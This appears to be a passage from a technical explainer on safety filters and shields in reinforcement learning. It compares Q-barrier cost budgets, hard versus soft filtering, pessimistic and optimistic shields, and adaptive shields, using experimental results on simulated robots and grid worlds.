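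The safety requirement is a cost budget for each episode. Four critics predict the cost of taking an action and continuing to the end of the episode, and the filter uses the highest of the four predictions. The margin of an action, which the researchers call the Q-barrier, is

margin = remaining budget − predicted future cost

An action passes if its margin is zero or more. An agent that has used 7 of a budget of 10 can take only actions with a predicted future cost of 3 or less. Unlike a fixed risk threshold, the test becomes stricter as the agent uses up its budget. In the experiments, the researchers loosened the test by multiplying the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the task.

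**Hard filtering** removes every candidate that fails and samples from the rest. If all fail, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

**Soft filtering** keeps every candidate but multiplies its weight by

exp( −overspend )

where the overspend is the amount by which the predicted cost exceeds the budget, or zero if it does not. Suppose the remaining budget is 3 and three equally likely candidates have predicted costs of 2, 4 and 6. Their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the agent picks them 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. Hard filtering would always pick the first. Without the extra budget factor, soft filtering would thus choose an action that fails the test on 29% of such decisions.

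Soft filtering avoids a sharp jump at the threshold. If the critic's predicted cost for an action rises from 2.9 to 3.1, hard filtering removes the action, while soft filtering lowers its weight by only about 10%. However, the agent can still choose an action whose predicted cost is slightly over the threshold, so soft filtering is unsuitable for a rule that the system must never break.

#### What the Q-barrier experiments found

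In Kwon and colleagues' tests on five simulated tasks, the agent with soft filtering earned a higher return than the unfiltered base agent on four, and after a few episodes its costs were lower on all five. On a task with a four-legged robot, the average return rose from 248 to 324 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. On the fifth task, with a two-legged running robot called HalfCheetah, the cost fell from 1.84 to 0.35, but the return fell from 253 to 154.

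Hard filtering, which removes every action that fails the safety test, gave similar results to soft filtering on most tasks. In a discrete-action grid world with hidden hazards, hard filtering slightly lowered both cost and reward. On HalfCheetah, it produced a higher return and a higher cost than soft filtering. The method's predictions were least accurate on this task, and the researchers suggest that small errors moved candidate actions back and forth across the threshold. Hard filtering is therefore not always safer when the test is unreliable.

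A separate grid-world experiment with a simpler version of the agent varied the strength of soft filtering by multiplying the overspend by a factor β.

| β | Average return | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 1.82 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.95 |

Raising β from 5 to 10 lowered the cost by about a tenth and the return by more than 40%. At β = 1, the rule also did better than one that penalized all predicted cost regardless of the remaining budget. The latter had a return of 0.63 at a cost of 1.83. Such a penalty discourages the agent from incurring cost even when it is well within its budget.

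The researchers proved that if the agent's first list contains an action within the budget, the episode's total cost can exceed the budget by at most the sum, over all steps, of three quantities: the critic's error, an allowance for the error in predicting the next state, and the difference in predicted cost between the chosen action and the lowest-cost candidate. If these quantities total 0.05 per step on average, the limit would allow a 200-step episode to exceed its budget by 10. The budgets for the 200-step tasks were between 0 and 5, so even small errors make the limit too loose to be useful.

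#### More candidates, more return and more cost

Kwon and colleagues also repeated the tests with 4, 8, 16 and 32 candidates. The number made little difference on two navigation tasks. More candidates raised both the return and the cost on HalfCheetah and, with hard filtering, on the four-legged robot.

The researchers explain that running robots have more controls, so a short list of candidates is more likely to miss actions that are both safe and rewarding. But better coverage cannot be the whole explanation. On HalfCheetah, while some budget remained, at least one candidate passed in 78.5% of decisions with a single candidate and 79.5% with 16. If each candidate had passed independently with a probability of 78.5%, four would have raised the figure above 99%. The failures must have been concentrated in states where nearly every candidate failed, and a longer list did not help there.

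Accumulated false acceptances are another possible cause, but this experiment did not isolate them. The agent sampled from the candidates that passed instead of picking the one with the highest value, so the effect in the earlier table would be weaker here. The fallback may have contributed, since searching for the lowest predicted cost also tends to find actions whose cost the critics underestimate. The experiment does show that a longer list can raise cost even with the filter on.

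### Strict and loose filters

A strict filter blocks an action unless there is good evidence that it is safe, while a loose filter allows an action unless there is good evidence that it is dangerous. Heck and colleagues define a version of each for rules that limit total risk. For their pessimistic shield, they assume that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible in situations that did not arise, and for their optimistic shield, they assume that it would have acted as safely as possible.

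Neither the pessimistic nor the optimistic shield makes good use of a limited risk allowance. In the example with two rooms, the pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both because it assumes that the other room already accounts for the permitted 50% risk. The optimistic shield allows the action in both, so the agent can fail every time. In the experiments, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as a shield that allows no risk, and the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

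Uncertainty about the system's probabilities creates a similar choice. Brorholt and colleagues estimate a range for each probability from the agent's experience. Their default method starts with a wide range and gives it the weight of a few imaginary observations. Suppose the range for an action's risk of failure starts at almost 0% to 100% and counts as 10 observations. The range narrows to 9% to 19% after 9 failures in 90 attempts, and to 9.9% to 10.9% after 99 failures in 990 attempts.

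These ranges shrink quickly but have no statistical guarantee. After the first 90 attempts, the bound that Galesloot and colleagues use would give a range of 0% to 27%, with a 1% chance of error.

Suppose the threshold is 12%. A strict filter compares the top of an action's risk range with the threshold, while a loose filter compares the bottom. If an action's true risk is 10%, the strict filter accepts it only after about 440 attempts, while the loose filter accepts it from the start. If the true risk is 20%, the strict filter rejects the action throughout, while the loose filter rejects it only after about 15 attempts and three failures.

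### A shield that adapts during Q-learning

The strict filter in this example could become less strict after 440 attempts at the action, but the agent never makes those attempts because the filter blocks the action. To solve this problem, Brorholt and colleagues let their Q-learning agent explore outside the shield. The designer specifies which transitions are possible, and the agent learns their probabilities.

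1. Every 1,000 episodes, the program estimates a range for each probability from all the transitions recorded so far.
2. For each action, it computes the highest risk consistent with these ranges over the next 100 steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.
3. The shield allows actions with a risk of at most 5%. If there are none, it allows every action within one percentage point of the safest.
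4. On 95% of steps, the agent takes the allowed action with the highest Q-value. On the other 5%, it picks at random from the full list, including blocked actions.
5. After each step, the agent updates its Q-values and the record of transitions.

When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random exploration to allowed actions, the agent tended to settle on the first acceptable route. In two of their five simulated environments, this kept it from finding better ones.

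Unfiltered exploration causes failures. In the example above, 440 attempts at an action with a 10% risk would cause about 44 failures before the strict filter accepted it. With four actions and 5% exploration, the agent would try the blocked action on 1.25% of its visits, so it would need about 35,000 visits to make those attempts. The method therefore suits systems that can tolerate occasional failures during training, but it cannot enforce a hard rule because the filter has no effect on one step in 20.

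In most of the environments, agents with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as agents with a shield that used the true probabilities. Agents without a shield were generally less safe, even though they received a large penalty for failure.

#### The price of not knowing the probabilities

One environment rewards the agent for visiting checkpoints near a gravity well, which can drag it in. The table gives the final policy's average reward and its share of unsafe episodes over 100 training runs. The adaptive shields differ in how many steps they look ahead.

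| Shield | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.4 | 99.2% |
| Adaptive, 6 steps | 24.6 | 47.1% |
| Adaptive, 50 steps | 19.4 | 13.2% |
| Adaptive, 100 steps | 8.3 | 4.0% |
| Adaptive, 200 steps | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| True probabilities | 19.9 | 4.5% |

Limiting the risk with a shield that used the true probabilities lowered the reward from 30.4 to 19.9. The adaptive shield with a 100-step horizon earned 8.3 at nearly the same risk. Most of this further drop comes from having to learn the probabilities, which makes the shield block acceptable actions and leaves the agent less free to explore. A better model could recover much of that drop without adding much risk.

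In another environment, the horizon also determined whether the agent took a safe road or a more rewarding one with a risk of slipping at each step. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the agent took the rewarding road and failed in 40.1% of episodes. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and never failed, but its reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

Updating the shield more often did not always help. Updating it every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 reduced the reward near the gravity well from 8.3 to −2.3. Each update changes which actions the agent can take, and in several environments the reward dropped at the first update before recovering. The theorem assumes that the filter stays the same, and these drops are a practical effect of breaking that assumption.

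A strict shield was not always safer either. In a task where an aircraft had to avoid another plane, the final policy under the strict shield was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, above the 5% threshold. The agent had found an imperfect route early, and repeated visits made that route look safer than less explored ones with wider ranges, so the strict shield kept the agent on it. A loose shield gave the agent more freedom to find alternatives. The strict shield also relied mostly on its rule for states with no acceptable action, which sets no upper limit on risk.

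### Other ways to loosen a filter with evidence

Data from another source can loosen a strict filter without new failures. Galesloot and colleagues build their filter entirely from logs. On an eight-by-eight FrozenLake grid, small datasets produced cautious policies that avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. With more data, the ranges narrowed and the filtered agents performed about as well as unfiltered ones. In a small Pac-Man maze, the worst 1% of filtered runs did better on average than the average unfiltered run at every dataset size. The method still depends on the logs covering the useful actions.

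*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a method that gradually expands the permitted region. Its filter avoids both predicted failures and situations where an ensemble of learned models is too uncertain. The agent collects data within this region, which improves the models and lets the next filter permit a little more. On a cart with a pole and a simulated walking robot, the method reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established safe learning methods and matched or exceeded their performance.

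This approach works because a neural network can generalize from permitted actions to similar ones just outside the permitted region. The shield of Brorholt and colleagues uses a table of separate transition counts, which cannot generalize this way, so it learns about a blocked action only when the agent tries it. Eisele and colleagues used continuous controls and an actor-critic. With a finite list of actions, the same approach would need a model that can relate one action to another.
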